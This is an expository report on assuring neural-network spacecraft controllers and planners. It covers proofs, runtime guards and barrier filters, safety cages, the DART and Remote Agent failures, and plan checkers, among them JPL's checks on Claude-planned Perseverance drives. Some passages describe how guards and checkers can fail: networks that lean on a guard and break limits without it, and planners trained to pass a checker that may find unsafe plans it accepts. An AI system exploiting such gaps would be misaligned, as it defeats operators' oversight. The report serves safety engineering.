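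When the proof failed, the verifier supplied a counterexample, and the team retrained both networks on points near it. This mattered because ordinary training had produced controllers that docked reliably but often broke the speed limit. One with two layers of 16 neurons docked in all 4,000 simulations but stayed within the limit in only 30%.

Another approach is to choose a type of controller that suits the proof. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) trained controllers that divide the possible states into cells and give one fixed command in each, which makes step 2 of the analysis exact. When the analysis found a possible violation, their program searched backwards for an earlier command to change. All three docking controllers then passed the analysis, with proofs that hold until the spacecraft docks. The controller with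 the most unsafe behaviour in simulation needed changes in 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total.

These results cover two thrusts and four numbers describing the spacecraft's state. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025) describes a US programme that partnered with researchers on a docking proof. The paper calls the proof state of the art but limited to small networks' inputs and outputs and relatively simple dynamics. The programme was exploring direct proof as an alternative to relying on a guard that overrides the network.

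### ESA's guidance networks

ESA researchers study guidance and control networks, which take a spacecraft's state and return a thrust command. *Certifying Guidance & Control Networks* (Origer, Izzo et al., 2024) examines networks with two hidden layers of 32 neurons and about 2,500 parameters. One steers a 4.6-year interplanetary transfer, and another controls a landing on the asteroid Psyche.

Origer and colleagues set a sample requirement for the landing: the spacecraft must arrive 1 km above the surface at no more than 15 m/s in at least 95% of cases, when its starting mass is uncertain by 5% either way. Its arrival time varies, so calculating its state at a fixed time cannot check this. They therefore approximated the state on arrival with a polynomial in the starting conditions. They used the polynomial to calculate the effect of the uncertainty in mass, and estimated that the spacecraft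 meets the speed limit in 98% of cases.

This analysis is useful, but it is not a proof like the docking results. The polynomial is accurate only near the planned trajectory, and Origer and colleagues could only estimate how near, one variable at a time, because they had to stop at the eighth order. They also assumed that the arrival velocities follow a bell curve, although the masses they started from were spread evenly. The 98% figure could therefore be too high or too low, whereas a proved bound, if its assumptions are true, can err only by being too pessimistic.

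### From a proved property to a safe spacecraft

Getting from "the property is proved" to "the spacecraft is safe" takes six premises:

1. The property includes everything that safety requires.
2. The equations allow for every way the spacecraft and nearby objects will move.
3. The network's inputs stay inside the region D and are as accurate as the proof assumes.
4. The flight computer produces the same outputs as the network in the proof.
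5. The network's stored numbers do not change in orbit.
6. The program that produced the proof made no mistake.

**The specification.** A network that never fires the thruster satisfies "never burn into the path of another object", so the example satellite's specification would also need a rule for when to burn. A sensible property can still be too weak. Mandal and colleagues' certificate has to fall by only one ten-millionth at each step, so the proof allows a fall from 1 to 0 to take ten million steps. In simulation, similar networks docked in 50 to 60 steps on average. *Proof-Carrying Evolution* (2026) observes that missions often need a guarantee of a certain strength, such as docking within a set time.

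The docking equations assume a circular orbit, a short distance between the spacecraft and no air drag. These assumptions are reasonable over 40 seconds, but small changes to a model of the dynamics can reverse a result. In one of Sasaki and colleagues' problems, three tools proved that a network steadies a pendulum when it updates its command 20 times a second. A fourth tool modelled the network as responding continuously and found a violation. InnoCube's slow reaction wheels would have undermined any proof that assumed they responded at once.

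The example satellite plans days ahead, so its model would have to allow for drag and tracking errors. A worst-case proof treats every position inside some boundary as possible, so a wider boundary requires a larger miss distance. In the earlier worked example, a miss of 280 m along the short axis was enough to meet NASA's collision probability target of about 3 in a million. Clearing a region that has only a 3 in a million chance of not containing the other object would take a miss of about 500 m. In a storm like the one in May 2024, the region would be far larger, and there might be no practical burn that clears it.

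A proof can allow for measurement error up to a stated limit, but someone has to show that the real error stays within that limit. If another operator's ephemeris omits a planned burn, the position in the conjunction message may be wrong by kilometres and still look normal. The network could then respond exactly as proved and still steer into the other satellite.

Many proof methods treat numbers as exact, but computers round them. Ladner and colleagues had to settle on one software version and a tolerance of 0.0001 for checking counterexamples, and they acknowledge that borderline cases can still change with the details of the calculation. Mandal and colleagues' certificate requires a fall of one ten-millionth, which is about the size of a rounding step in 32-bit arithmetic near 1. A flight computer that rounds differently could produce a slightly different thrust and violate that requirement.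 Engineers can require wider margins or use controllers like those of Kresse and colleagues, which run as digital circuits without rounding.

Radiation can flip a bit in the memory that stores a neural network, and the satellite then runs a different network from the one in the proof. In the usual 32-bit format, flipping one particular bit turns a stored 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. A network with 2,500 parameters has 80,000 bits. Proving the property again for every possible single-bit flip would take 56 days at one minute per proof, and there are 3.2 billion possible pairs of flips. Using error-correcting memory and regularly comparing the stored numbers with a protected copy is more practical, but this does not catch every error inside the processor during a calculation.

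Verifiers, the programs that produce these proofs, can have bugs. To catch tools that report false proofs, the 2026 verifier competition included some problems with known answers and others with counterexamples that standard searches struggle to find. It deducted 150 points for a wrong answer and gave 10 for a right one. Running two independently written verifiers gives some protection against bugs.

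Engineers have established ways to reduce rounding errors, bit flips and software bugs. It is much harder to find a missing requirement or to be sure that a model covers the next storm, and a longer or more exact proof would not help with either.

### Why cameras are harder

A docking controller that reads positions and velocities has four inputs, and an engineer can write down the range of each. Even a small grayscale image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs and about 10²⁴⁰⁸² possible values, nearly all of them noise. The proof should cover every image the camera could take of the target, in any sunlight and from any angle, but no one knows how to write that set as a list of conditions. Goodloe makes the same point with the example of a developer who may have gigabytes of bird pictures but no specification of a hummingbird.

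Researchers often prove only that a network's answer for a given image stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a small amount. Several problems in the 2026 competition allow changes of up to 1/255 of a pixel's range. This covers slight sensor noise, but a shadow moving across a docking port changes many pixels by far more.

One way around the problem is to replace the camera with a second network that generates images. For an aircraft on a taxiway, researchers trained a generator to produce the camera's view from the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. They joined the generator to the controller to form a single network with four inputs. Proofs about this network cover every image the generator can produce, but not real views it cannot produce, such as those with glare that was absent from its training data.

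Another approach uses a detailed three-dimensional scan to compute the images a camera would capture as it moves. This ties the images to real geometry, but the examples Ladner and colleagues give are movements of a hundredth of a millimetre or rotations of 0.00025 degrees. A spacecraft approaching a target moves much further than that between frames.

Engineers can also divide the task. They treat the vision network as an instrument that reports a position with an error of up to, say, 20 cm, and prove that the controller docks safely for every error within that limit. The proof then involves only a few numbers again. They still have to test whether the error stays within 20 cm, and that testing has statistical limits.

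## Limiting a learned controller in flight

When operators cannot verify a neural network thoroughly enough by proof or testing, they can still restrict what the network can do. Runtime assurance puts a separate, simpler mechanism between the network and the spacecraft. This guard checks the network's commands in flight and overrides them before the spacecraft breaks a safety limit. Engineers must still verify the guard, but it is small enough for verification methods that do not work on the network.

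### Monitor, switching rule and backup

The best-known guard is an automatic system that protects pilots. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student who passed out in a tight turn in an F-16 in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

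Such a system has three parts. A monitor follows the aircraft's state and the commands it receives, a switching rule determines when to intervene, and a backup controller flies the escape maneuver. None of these parts depends on how the pilot, or a neural network in the pilot's place, chooses commands, so developers can retrain the network without verifying the guard again. Hobbs and colleagues add that a guard should increase confidence in the main controller, but that engineers still need some confidence in that controller to begin with.

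The switching rule has to act before anything has gone wrong. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything, but it can no longer stop. The rule must keep the car in states from which it can still stop, a smaller set than the states in which it has not crashed.

The two main kinds of guard are switching guards and filters. A switching guard passes the network's commands through unchanged until the last safe moment, then hands control to a backup controller. A filter replaces each unsafe command with the nearest safe one, so its corrections are often small. It does this without a separate backup controller.

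### The nearest safe command

Let x be the spacecraft's state and u the command to its thrusters. Engineers choose a function h so that the safe set consists of the states where

h(x) ≥ 0.

The filter then allows only commands that satisfy the barrier condition

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −γ h(x),

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and γ is a positive constant. At the edge of the safe set h is zero, so h may not fall any further. Inside the set h may fall, but only in proportion to its remaining value, so it can approach zero without passing it. If some command within the thrusters' limits always meets this condition, h is called a control barrier function. At each step the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

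minimise ‖u − u_network‖² subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −γ h(x) and |u| ≤ u_max.

The thrust limit u_max causes trouble if engineers choose h carelessly. Meinert, Baldauf and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Guaranteed Imitation Learning from Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, simulated a craft that must stay out of a sphere around its target. A planner that restricted only the craft's position reached a point where no permitted thrust could keep it out. They solved this by building the stopping distance into the barrier. For a head-on approach at speed v, with a distance h left, the idea reduces to

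H = h − v²/(2 u_max).

Their thrusters can slow the craft by 0.082 m/s each second, so at 1 m/s it needs about 6 m to stop.

The docking benchmark's speed limit gives a barrier that is simple enough to work by hand:

h = 0.2 + 2nd − v, where d is the distance to the target and n = 0.001027 per second.

Suppose the 12 kg craft is approaching along the target's orbit, 100 m away, at 0.400 m/s. The limit there is 0.405 m/s, so h is about 0.005. If the craft accelerates towards the target at a rate a, then ḣ = −2nv − a, and the barrier condition becomes

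a ≤ γh − 2nv.

With γ set at 0.1 per second (a value chosen for illustration), the right-hand side is 0.00054 − 0.00082, or about −0.0003 m/s², so the craft must brake with a force of at least 0.0034 N. If the network commands a full 1 N towards the target, the filter substitutes 0.0034 N of braking, but it leaves any harder braking command unchanged. A switching guard would predict that full thrust takes the craft to 0.48 m/s after one second, and would switch to the backup.

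Even at the limit, the craft needs about 0.01 N of braking at 100 m, or 1% of the thruster's force, and less at shorter distances. A safe command therefore always exists in this case.

However, a guard enforces only the rule its designers wrote. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) uses this speed limit in a version of the task where arriving within 20 m of the target at more than 0.2 m/s counts as a crash. The limit at 20 m is 0.24 m/s, so a craft can stay within the limit and still be counted as crashing.

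### Training with and without a guard

Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 controllers by reinforcement learning (trial and error) to find out how a guard affects the learner. The table gives their results for docking in two dimensions with one learning algorithm and one kind of switching guard. Each row is an average over ten networks, each tested 100 times.

| Training | Docked, guard on | Docked, guard off | Steps per run that broke a limit, guard off |
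|---|---|---|---|
| No guard, no penalty | 60% | 47% | 132 |
| No guard, penalty for speeding | 67% | 68% | 1.1 |
| Guard, no penalty | 85% | 83% | 155 |
| Guard, penalty whenever it intervened | 88% | 89% | 1.2 |

The networks in the third row docked about as often without the guard as with it, but without it they broke a speed limit in about two thirds of their steps. They had learned to dock but relied on the guard to keep them within the speed limit. Penalizing the networks slightly each time the guard intervened prevented this. Networks that had never trained with a guard, but were penalized for speeding, also kept to the limits almost all the time.

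The network's dependence on the guard varied with the random seed used in training. With a different switching guard and no penalty, the success rate fell from 92% to 34% when Hamilton and colleagues turned the guard off. It would be wrong to count such a network and its guard as two layers of protection in an assurance case, because they provide only one. An easy remedy is to test the network in simulation with the guard off before relying on both.

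In *Shielded Deep Reinforcement Learning for Complex Spacecraft Tasking*, Reed, Schaub and Lahijanian (2024) found the same dependence and also measured the drawbacks of the guard. They trained networks to choose every three minutes between charging a satellite's battery, slowing its reaction wheels and taking one of two kinds of image. The battery had to stay above 20% and the wheels below 80% of their top speed. The guard, which they call a shield, replaced any choice that seemed too likely to break these rules. The table shows results from 1,000 simulated runs of 90 choices each, using a guard that looks two steps ahead.

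| Training | Guard in use | Task completed | Safety rule broken | Satellite failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for the task | no | 92.7% | 55.3% | 10.9% |
| Rewarded for the task | yes | 82.0% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Rewarded for the task and safety | no | 90.9% | 11.7% | 1.4% |
| Rewarded for the task and safety | yes | 86.2% | 0.9% | 0% |
| Rewarded for both, with the guard on in training | yes | 72.6% | 1.2% | 0% |

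The best results came from a network that learned the safety rules without a guard and then flew with one. The guard rejected over half the choices of the networks that trained with it, and nothing in their reward discouraged such choices.

The formal guarantee behind these figures is much weaker than the figures suggest. At each step, the guard allows an action if its estimated risk is below 5%. If the true risk were 5% at every step, the chance of completing 90 steps without a violation would be 0.95⁹⁰, or about 1%. In the simulations it was about 99%, so the evidence for safety comes from the simulator and not from the guarantee. Stronger guarantees proved unusable. Reed and colleagues tried a design that tolerated no risk, and it never found a safe action. *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics* (2024) reports the same problem in a similar task, where no action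 met the standard of "remain safe for all time", even though every guarded satellite stayed safe and every unguarded one failed within ten orbits.

Work from 2026 uses filters more than shields. Yang and Ben-Larbi (2026), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Reorientation with Pointing Keep-Out Constraint*, trained a network to turn a spacecraft without pointing its telescope at a forbidden region, such as the area around the Sun. In 10,000 simulated turns, the network violated this constraint 2.66% of the time on its own and never with a barrier filter. The filter increased the average turn time from 27.8 to 28.5 seconds. A more cautious setting raised it to 37 seconds and more than doubled the share of turns that never settled on the target. The simulations included no outside disturbances and used the same spacecraft mass properties as the training, so the lack of violations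 is weak evidence of safety for a spacecraft that differs from its model.

Meinert and colleagues trained a network to imitate a planner that was too slow for real-time use. A network trained only to imitate the planner left the permitted approach corridor. They also penalised their own network for breaking the barrier condition, and with the filter on it stayed inside the corridor and needed smaller corrections. The network and filter together took at most 33 of the available 100 milliseconds on a cheap microcontroller.

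*AI-Augmented Model Predictive Control for Safe and Adaptive Rendezvous and Proximity Operations* (2026) relies mainly on a conventional planner for protection and makes a barrier filter an optional last layer. *Chance-Constrained Inspection Viewpoint Sequencing for On-Orbit Servicing via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that filters certify safety only for an assumed model and don't let mission designers set a tolerated probability of violation. The criticism is fair because an operator needs that probability to compare the filter with a collision threshold. An alternative is to assume the worst disturbance within stated bounds, as Breeden and Panagou (2021) did for docking in *Guaranteed Safe Spacecraft Docking with Control Barrier Functions*. Their method still guarantees arrival, but when conditions are better than the worst case, the craft must avoid some states that would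 be safe.

Evidence from orbit is scarce. InnoCube's guard never had to intervene, and the US Air Force Research Laboratory's guard ran but had no authority to intervene. On Astrobee, the software successfully fell back to the standard controller once, but that robot could simply hold still.

### The safety cage

The European machine learning handbook treats the guard as one part of a safety cage. ECSS divides a system's states into safe, warning and catastrophic, and the cage is a set of rules that prevent any transition from a warning state to a catastrophic one. Each rule triggers either an inhibition, which blocks a change, or an action, which forces one. The rules must be loose enough for the learned component to remain useful but strict enough to stop dangerous outputs.

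ECSS lists building blocks that engineers can combine. The examples here apply them to the example satellite.

| Building block | Possible use on the example satellite |
|---|---|
| Written rules | Block any burn whose new path passes too close to another object |
| Distribution check | Flag a covariance larger than any in the training data |
| Reference software | Compare the network's burn with one from a conventional program |
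| Voting scheme | Give the conventional program more say as the closest approach nears |
| Redundant software | Let the conventional program take over during a storm |
| Performance monitoring | Raise an alarm if the network suddenly burns far more or less often |
| Reference hardware | Use a motion sensor to confirm that a burn had the intended effect |
| Physical gate | Cut power to the thruster after a maximum burn time |
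| Human in the loop | Let a controller veto or order a burn |

ECSS suggests a human in the loop where the risk is high and no software safeguard is adequate, or where trust is limited. Its example is a person checking a computed rocket launch plan for major errors. That works because operators can delay the launch until the check is finished, which they can't do with a conjunction.

The handbook also suggests that once engineers have fixed the cage's limits, they can penalise the network during training for approaching them. The docking and tasking experiments support this, since networks with an incentive to learn the limits needed the guard less often.

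In ECSS's rendezvous example, a Kalman filter, a standard method of combining predictions with measurements, calculates the range in which the learned component's distance estimate should fall. If the estimate falls outside that range, the spacecraft can return to its other sensors or move away. ECSS warns that switching from the learned component to the backup may itself take the spacecraft through unsafe states. The design also assumes that the other sensors are right and that the spacecraft has somewhere safe to go.

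### When there is no safe fallback

Every guard depends on a fallback that is safe to start from wherever the spacecraft is. For many satellites, the fallback is to stop work, turn the solar panels to the Sun and wait for instructions. In open orbit this is usually safe for hours or days. The tasking experiments rely on a similar fallback when the guard switches the satellite to charging.

Near another spacecraft, doing nothing can cause a collision. According to the docking equations, if the craft in the worked example loses its thrusters at 100 m and 0.40 m/s, orbital motion bends its path so that it passes about 25 m from the target's centre. If it loses them at 20 m and 0.24 m/s, the path has less time to bend and the craft passes within 2 m of the centre, which is a collision for most pairs of spacecraft.

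The main danger for the example satellite is that the network delays a burn too long, and switching the network off would only prolong the delay. The conventional program that guards the network must therefore intervene while a burn can still prevent a collision. A push of 1 cm/s along the orbit moves the satellite by about 170 m after one orbit and 1.3 km after twelve hours. If the program intervenes only one orbit before the close approach, the backup needs a push more than seven times as strong as it would have needed twelve hours before to move the satellite the same distance. A weak thruster may be unable to deliver that push, and there may be no time to screen the new path for other objects.

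So the switching rule needs a deadline for each conjunction, calculated from what the backup can do. This limits how long the network can wait for better tracking, and being able to wait was one of the main reasons for using a network.

### The DART collision

In 2005 NASA's DART (Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology) spacecraft activated its fallback but still collided with its target, MUBLCOM, an old but working communications satellite that it was meant to approach and manoeuvre around. Orbital Sciences built DART, which cost 110 million dollars. The spacecraft had no learned component and could not receive commands from the ground. Its software, much of it inherited from a rocket, followed a fixed, timed sequence. NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results* describes what happened after the launch on 15 April.

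DART's problems began with its navigation software, which continually estimated the spacecraft's position and speed and compared them with measurements. When the two disagreed too much, the software discarded its estimates and started again from the main GPS receiver's readings. The receiver's velocity readings were off by about 0.6 m/s, so the new estimates also drifted, and the software reset about every three minutes. Each cycle led to needless thruster firings.

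Several checks should have caught this. The team knew about the receiver's error but never installed the fix. The simulator modeled the receiver's velocity measurements as perfect, so the problem did not appear in simulated flights. The software was required to tolerate an error of 2 m/s, but its design could not. Shortly before launch, engineers also changed how much weight the software gave to its own estimates, and schedule pressure kept them from testing the change properly. The original setting would have ended the cycle of resets.

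DART was supposed to switch to an accurate close-range sensor by flying through an imaginary sphere, 6.3 m in radius, located 200 m behind MUBLCOM. It missed the sphere by less than 2 m, so the sensor reported the direction to MUBLCOM but never the distance, and DART steered straight at the satellite.

DART's collision avoidance activated 1 minute and 23 seconds before impact. If DART was closing at a constant 1.5 m/s, its speed at the collision, it still had about 125 m to stop or turn. But the avoidance software used the same navigation data as the guidance. According to those data, at the moment of impact MUBLCOM was 130 m away and DART was retreating from it at 0.3 m/s.

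The collision pushed MUBLCOM into an orbit 1.2 nautical miles (about 2.2 km) higher, according to *NASA Releases DART Accident Report Summary* (2006), but did not seriously damage the satellite. Ground controllers had watched DART waste fuel but could not intervene, and they did not know about the collision at the time. "This almost worked," the chief investigator, Scott Croomes, said in *A Wealth of Errors Led to DART Spacecraft's Failure, Chief Investigator Says*.

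A perfect barrier filter would not have saved DART, because it would have calculated h from the same wrong position data, found a large and growing margin, and let every command through. Running the avoidance software on its own computer would not have helped either, since both computers would have received that data. Engineers who separate only memory and processors will miss this kind of common-cause failure, because it lies in the data.

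Suppose, as a rough illustration, that a controller and its guard each fail once in 1,000 approaches. If the failures are independent, both fail on the same approach once in a million. If one in ten of the controller's failures comes from bad data that also disables the guard, both fail about once in 10,000 approaches, a hundred times as often.

### Independent sensors and safer paths

NASA's DART investigators recommended that future rendezvous craft carry a collision-avoidance sensor that is completely independent of the main navigation. They also found that DART's failure analysis had covered the complete loss of a navigation component but not a component that kept running and performed badly. For a neural network that estimates distance from a camera, a simple laser or radar rangefinder could provide the second measurement. It only needs to be accurate enough to distinguish a target 10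 m away from one 130 m away, which is less accuracy than docking requires.

Independence is harder to achieve for the example satellite, because its network and its conventional guard both rely on conjunction messages from the ground. If another operator leaves a planned burn out of its ephemeris, both will use the same wrong position for that operator's satellite. A second tracking service would help with that error, but it would help less in a storm like the one in May 2024, when everyone's drag forecasts were poor for the same reason.

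Planners can also choose passively safe trajectories, which need no fallback because the craft misses its target even if it loses all control. These suit inspection and the early stages of a rendezvous. They become harder within about 100 m, where a craft often has to thrust continuously to follow its path, and docking is meant to end in contact. ESA notes, in introducing its guidelines for close-proximity operations, that most earlier missions of this kind had people in the loop. In Meinert and colleagues' simulation, which follows those guidelines, the craft stops at two decision points, 15 m and 2.3 m from the target's centre, and enters the keep-out zone only through a narrow cone. These stops give the system or a person time to find a fault before the craft moves closer, though holding position still takes working thrusters and navigation.

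In the last few metres before docking, the best protection is to move slowly. DART hit MUBLCOM at 1.5 m/s, and neither spacecraft broke apart. A docking speed limit therefore reduces both the chance of a collision and the harm from one, though it cannot do this for debris that arrives at 10 km per second.

The operator of the example satellite could apply the idea of passive safety by making an avoidance burn the default. For each serious conjunction, a conventional program would schedule a screened burn well in advance, and the network could only postpone it, up to the deadline, or reduce it within set limits. If the network then crashed or froze, the satellite would still perform the burn. Some burns would be unnecessary, and each of these would use fuel and change a path that other operators are trying to predict.

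## Checking each mission plan before it runs

A guard that checks one command at a time may allow a series of commands that are harmless individually but together drain the battery. Planning software produces plans hours or days ahead, so engineers can have the whole plan checked before it starts. They can then assure each plan instead of the planner, which could be an untrusted neural network. A trusted checker tests each plan against rules about resources, timing and safety, and the spacecraft runs only the plans that pass.

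NASA's Earth Observing-1 satellite had typical rules of this kind. One of its cameras could stay on for no more than 19 minutes because of the heat (Tran, Chien and colleagues, 2005, *Safe Agents in Space*). Checking a plan against this rule means finding each command that turns the camera on and measuring the time until the next command that turns it off.

### When checking is easier than planning

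Ten tasks can run in about 3.6 million orders, and a planner may have to search through many of them to find one that satisfies every rule. A checker goes through a given order only once, updating the battery level, memory use and clock after each task. Like a runtime guard, the checker can be short enough to verify.

Checking becomes harder when the plan can unfold in several ways. If each of the ten tasks may finish early, on time or late, one plan has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible timings. Running programs side by side raises the number further, since two ten-step programs can interleave in 184,756 ways. Checking may be no easier than planning when nobody can write down the rule a plan must satisfy. For example, software can calculate a hill's slope from a height map, but not whether the sand on it will hold a wheel.

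### The Remote Agent experiment

In May 1999, the Remote Agent program took control of Deep Space 1, a probe NASA had launched the previous October to test new technology. Operators gave it goals instead of detailed commands. A planner turned the goals into a schedule of tasks, an executive turned the tasks into commands, and a third part, Livingstone, diagnosed faults and suggested recoveries. All three used rules and models that engineers had written. A single command, from the ground or from the probe's own fault protection, could switch off the whole experiment.

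Two years earlier, a NASA group had analysed part of the executive by model checking, which explores every state that a simplified model of a program can reach. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, reports that the group spent about 12 person-weeks reducing about 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model. The checker then explored up to 200,000 states in at most 20 seconds. It found five errors that the programmers acknowledged testing would probably have missed. One only caused unnecessary work, but the other four occurred when concurrent tasks interrupted each other at the wrong moment.

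One of the four concerned a task that slept until a signal told it that something on the spacecraft had changed:

1. The task looks for new signals, finds none and decides to sleep.
2. Before it falls asleep, something changes and a signal arrives.
3. The task goes to sleep anyway and misses the signal.

The group's suggested remedy was to forbid interruptions between the decision and the sleep.

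Remote Agent took over at 11:04 a.m. Pacific time on Monday 17 May. It had met 70% of its objectives by 7 the next morning, when operators saw that a command had not run as expected. The executive had stopped because two of its tasks were each waiting for a signal that only the other could send. The same kind of error had been found in 1997 in a different part of the code. The operators ended the run and found the fault that afternoon. On Friday they completed the remaining objectives in a new six-hour run. They also wrote a correction but did not send it, because they had not tested it enough and thought the fault very unlikely to recur.

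Havelund and colleagues give two reasons why the earlier analysis had not removed the error. The 1997 project was a trial of model checking, neither assigned nor staffed to validate the whole executive, and programmers wrote the faulty code after the project ended. Over 300 hours of testing on JPL's flight testbed had also missed the error, because it occurred only through an unlikely coincidence of timing. After the failure, the NASA group challenged itself to find the error over a weekend without being told where it was. By Sunday morning the group had reproduced the deadlock in a model, helped by members who recognised the pattern from 1997.

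The analysis could therefore have found this error, but nobody had applied it to the code that flew. A plan checker that tested Remote Agent's schedule against battery, timing and pointing rules would probably have missed the error, because the fault was in the software that carried out the schedule.

### The AI-planned drives on Mars

For 28 years, human drivers have planned the routes of NASA's Mars rovers by placing waypoints, usually no more than 100 m apart. In December 2025, JPL engineers had Claude, a generative AI model made by Anthropic, place the waypoints for two drives by the Perseverance rover. The engineers treated Claude's routes as proposals to check.

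JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) lists the main inputs as high-resolution orbital images and data on the slope of the ground. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that the engineers supplied material from their years of driving the rover. The model identified hazards such as boulders and sand ripples, built a path from ten-metre segments, and reviewed and revised its own waypoints. It wrote its commands in Rover Markup Language, a format JPL developed for earlier rovers.

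The engineers ran these commands through a "digital twin", a virtual copy of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables. JPL says this step was meant to ensure that the commands were compatible with the flight software, while Anthropic says it checked the rover's projected positions and predicted hazards along the route. The difference matters because commands that are compatible with the software can still drive the rover into soft sand.

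The engineers then reviewed the route themselves and made minor changes. In Anthropic's example, photographs from the ground more clearly showed sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor, and the drivers divided the route more finely there. Anthropic says Claude had not seen those photographs, although JPL says the AI used the same imagery and data that human planners rely on. If Anthropic's account is right, the reviewers improved the plan because they had information that Claude lacked.

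Perseverance drove 210 m on 8 December and 246 m on 10 December. Two successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 78%, by the same calculation as for test flights. The drives also tested the whole process rather than Claude alone, because people had corrected the route and the rover could steer itself between waypoints. In its standard autonomous mode, Perseverance avoids obstacles that its cameras detect and keep-out zones that human planners have drawn. It has covered about three quarters of its total distance this way, according to *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026).

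The engineers estimate that using Claude would halve the time needed to plan a route. Loupia (August 2026) reported in *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars* that NASA was testing an AI tool for preparing the rover's routes. This may refer to the December drives or to later work.

### Planners that act without ground review

The December routes could wait on Earth until the engineers were satisfied. Plans that have to change after they leave the ground cannot.

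| System | What makes the plan | What checks it before it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Perseverance drives, December 2025 | Generative model on Earth | Simulation, then engineers |
| Earth Observing-1 | Scheduling software in orbit | Two further layers of onboard software |
| Perseverance's Onboard Planner | Search-based software on Mars | The planner's own rules, backed by the rover's fault protection |
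| CAPSTONE | Neural network on board | A separate onboard program |

Earth Observing-1 ran its planning software for over 12 years from 2003. The software analysed images in orbit and could then change the satellite's plan "without interaction from the ground", as Sherwood, Chien and colleagues (2004) put it. This took about an hour, according to Tech Briefs. A satellite in low orbit typically contacts the ground eight times a day, or once every three hours on average, so the plan could change and run before anyone on Earth knew.

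Other software took over the reviewers' job. If the planner left a camera on too long, the executive below it would send a command to turn it off, and if that failed, the flight software would shut the camera down. Tran and colleagues give an example from April 2004, when a timing bug made one image-processing step appear to have failed. The planner had already committed to the next step and could not withdraw it in time, but the executive blocked it.

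Perseverance's Onboard Planner has controlled the rover's schedule since 5 October 2023. Before then, the rover followed times the ground team had fixed in advance, according to Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026) in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*. It now revises its schedule about 16 times a day as tasks finish early, run late or fail. A radio signal takes between 4 and 24 minutes to reach Mars, according to Buntz (2026) in *NASA tests AI route planning for Perseverance rover drives on Mars*. Requiring approval from Earth for each revision would defeat the purpose of rescheduling, because at the longest delay, 16 round trips would take nearly 13 hours a day, even if the reviewers answered instantly and radio contact never broke.

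JPL therefore had to assure the planner itself. *Trusted Autonomy on Mars* (Reich and Chien, 2025) describes how the team showed that the planner always finishes and modelled how its running time grows with the number of activities. The team also simplified the planner by having it place each activity once, without going back to try alternatives. Engineers had tested Earth Observing-1's planner mainly on whole scenarios, but the Mars team judged this insufficient because a small change in temperature or task length can produce a different schedule. The team tested individual functions first and then used real plans from about 500 Martian days of earlier operations.

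The 182 test cases led to 59 problem reports. By January 2025 another six anomalies had appeared in flight, but none forced the team to return to the old method. Chien (2026), in *Trusted AI on Mars*, counts over 400 plans and 700 Martian days by December 2025. The planner has raised the rover's scientific productivity by more than 10%, according to Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026). This is a strong record for a search-based planner whose code engineers could analyse, but much of that analysis would not apply to a neural network.

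The closest case to the example satellite is CAPSTONE, a small spacecraft sent to the Moon. Its operator, Advanced Space, reports that an onboard neural network designed a manoeuvre and a separate program called Safety Check then validated it. The company says a software failure during an earlier attempt inadvertently tested the onboard error handling.

### Does a checked plan need a trustworthy planner?

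Checking every plan before it runs does not necessarily remove the need to assure the planner. The argument that it does assumes that a plan can do harm only through its commands, and that the checker blocks every plan whose commands would be unsafe. If both assumptions hold, any plan that passes is safe, regardless of how well the planner works or whether anyone can understand it.

A plan can also do harm by omitting a necessary burn, which a checker that examines only planned burns would miss. The operator could require the example satellite's network to output its full plan for the next two days, including the latest burn that would still avoid each serious conjunction. The checker could then reject a plan with a burn missing. Engineers could also inspect the plan before it runs, much as Smith and colleagues wanted for the task networks on ASTERIA.

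The argument also needs a checker that misses nothing. Let q be the share of the planner's proposals that are unsafe and m the share of those that the checker misses. If every safe plan passes, the share of passed plans that are unsafe is

qm / (qm + 1 − q).

The table assumes that the checker misses 1% of unsafe plans.

| Unsafe plans among those proposed | Unsafe plans among those that pass |
|---|---|
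| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 900 |
| 9 in 10 | 1 in 12 |

With the same checker, the worst planner is about 8,000 times as dangerous as the best. The real difference may be larger, because a planner that keeps trying until a plan passes, or that developers have trained to pass, may find unsafe plans that the checker accepts. Checking every plan reduces how much assurance the planner needs, but removes the need only if m is zero.

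**Missing and mistaken rules.** One reason m can be above zero is that no rule covers a particular hazard. In late 2024, Perseverance's human planners chose a route up a slope that looked easy because it was only moderately steep and resembled ground that rovers had crossed before. Maimone and colleagues report that the soil was so loose that the wheels slipped, and the rover's limit on wheel slip, applied during driving, stopped several drives early. A checker that tested only for steepness and visible obstacles would have approved the route.

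Rules can also be too strict. In January 2005, operators manually switched on Earth Observing-1's transceiver for an unscheduled contact. One rule allowed the transceiver to go only from off to on or from on to off. The next contact began with a command to turn on the transceiver, which was apparently already on, so the planner deleted that contact from its schedule. This did not directly endanger the satellite, but the operators lost a chance to see what it was doing.

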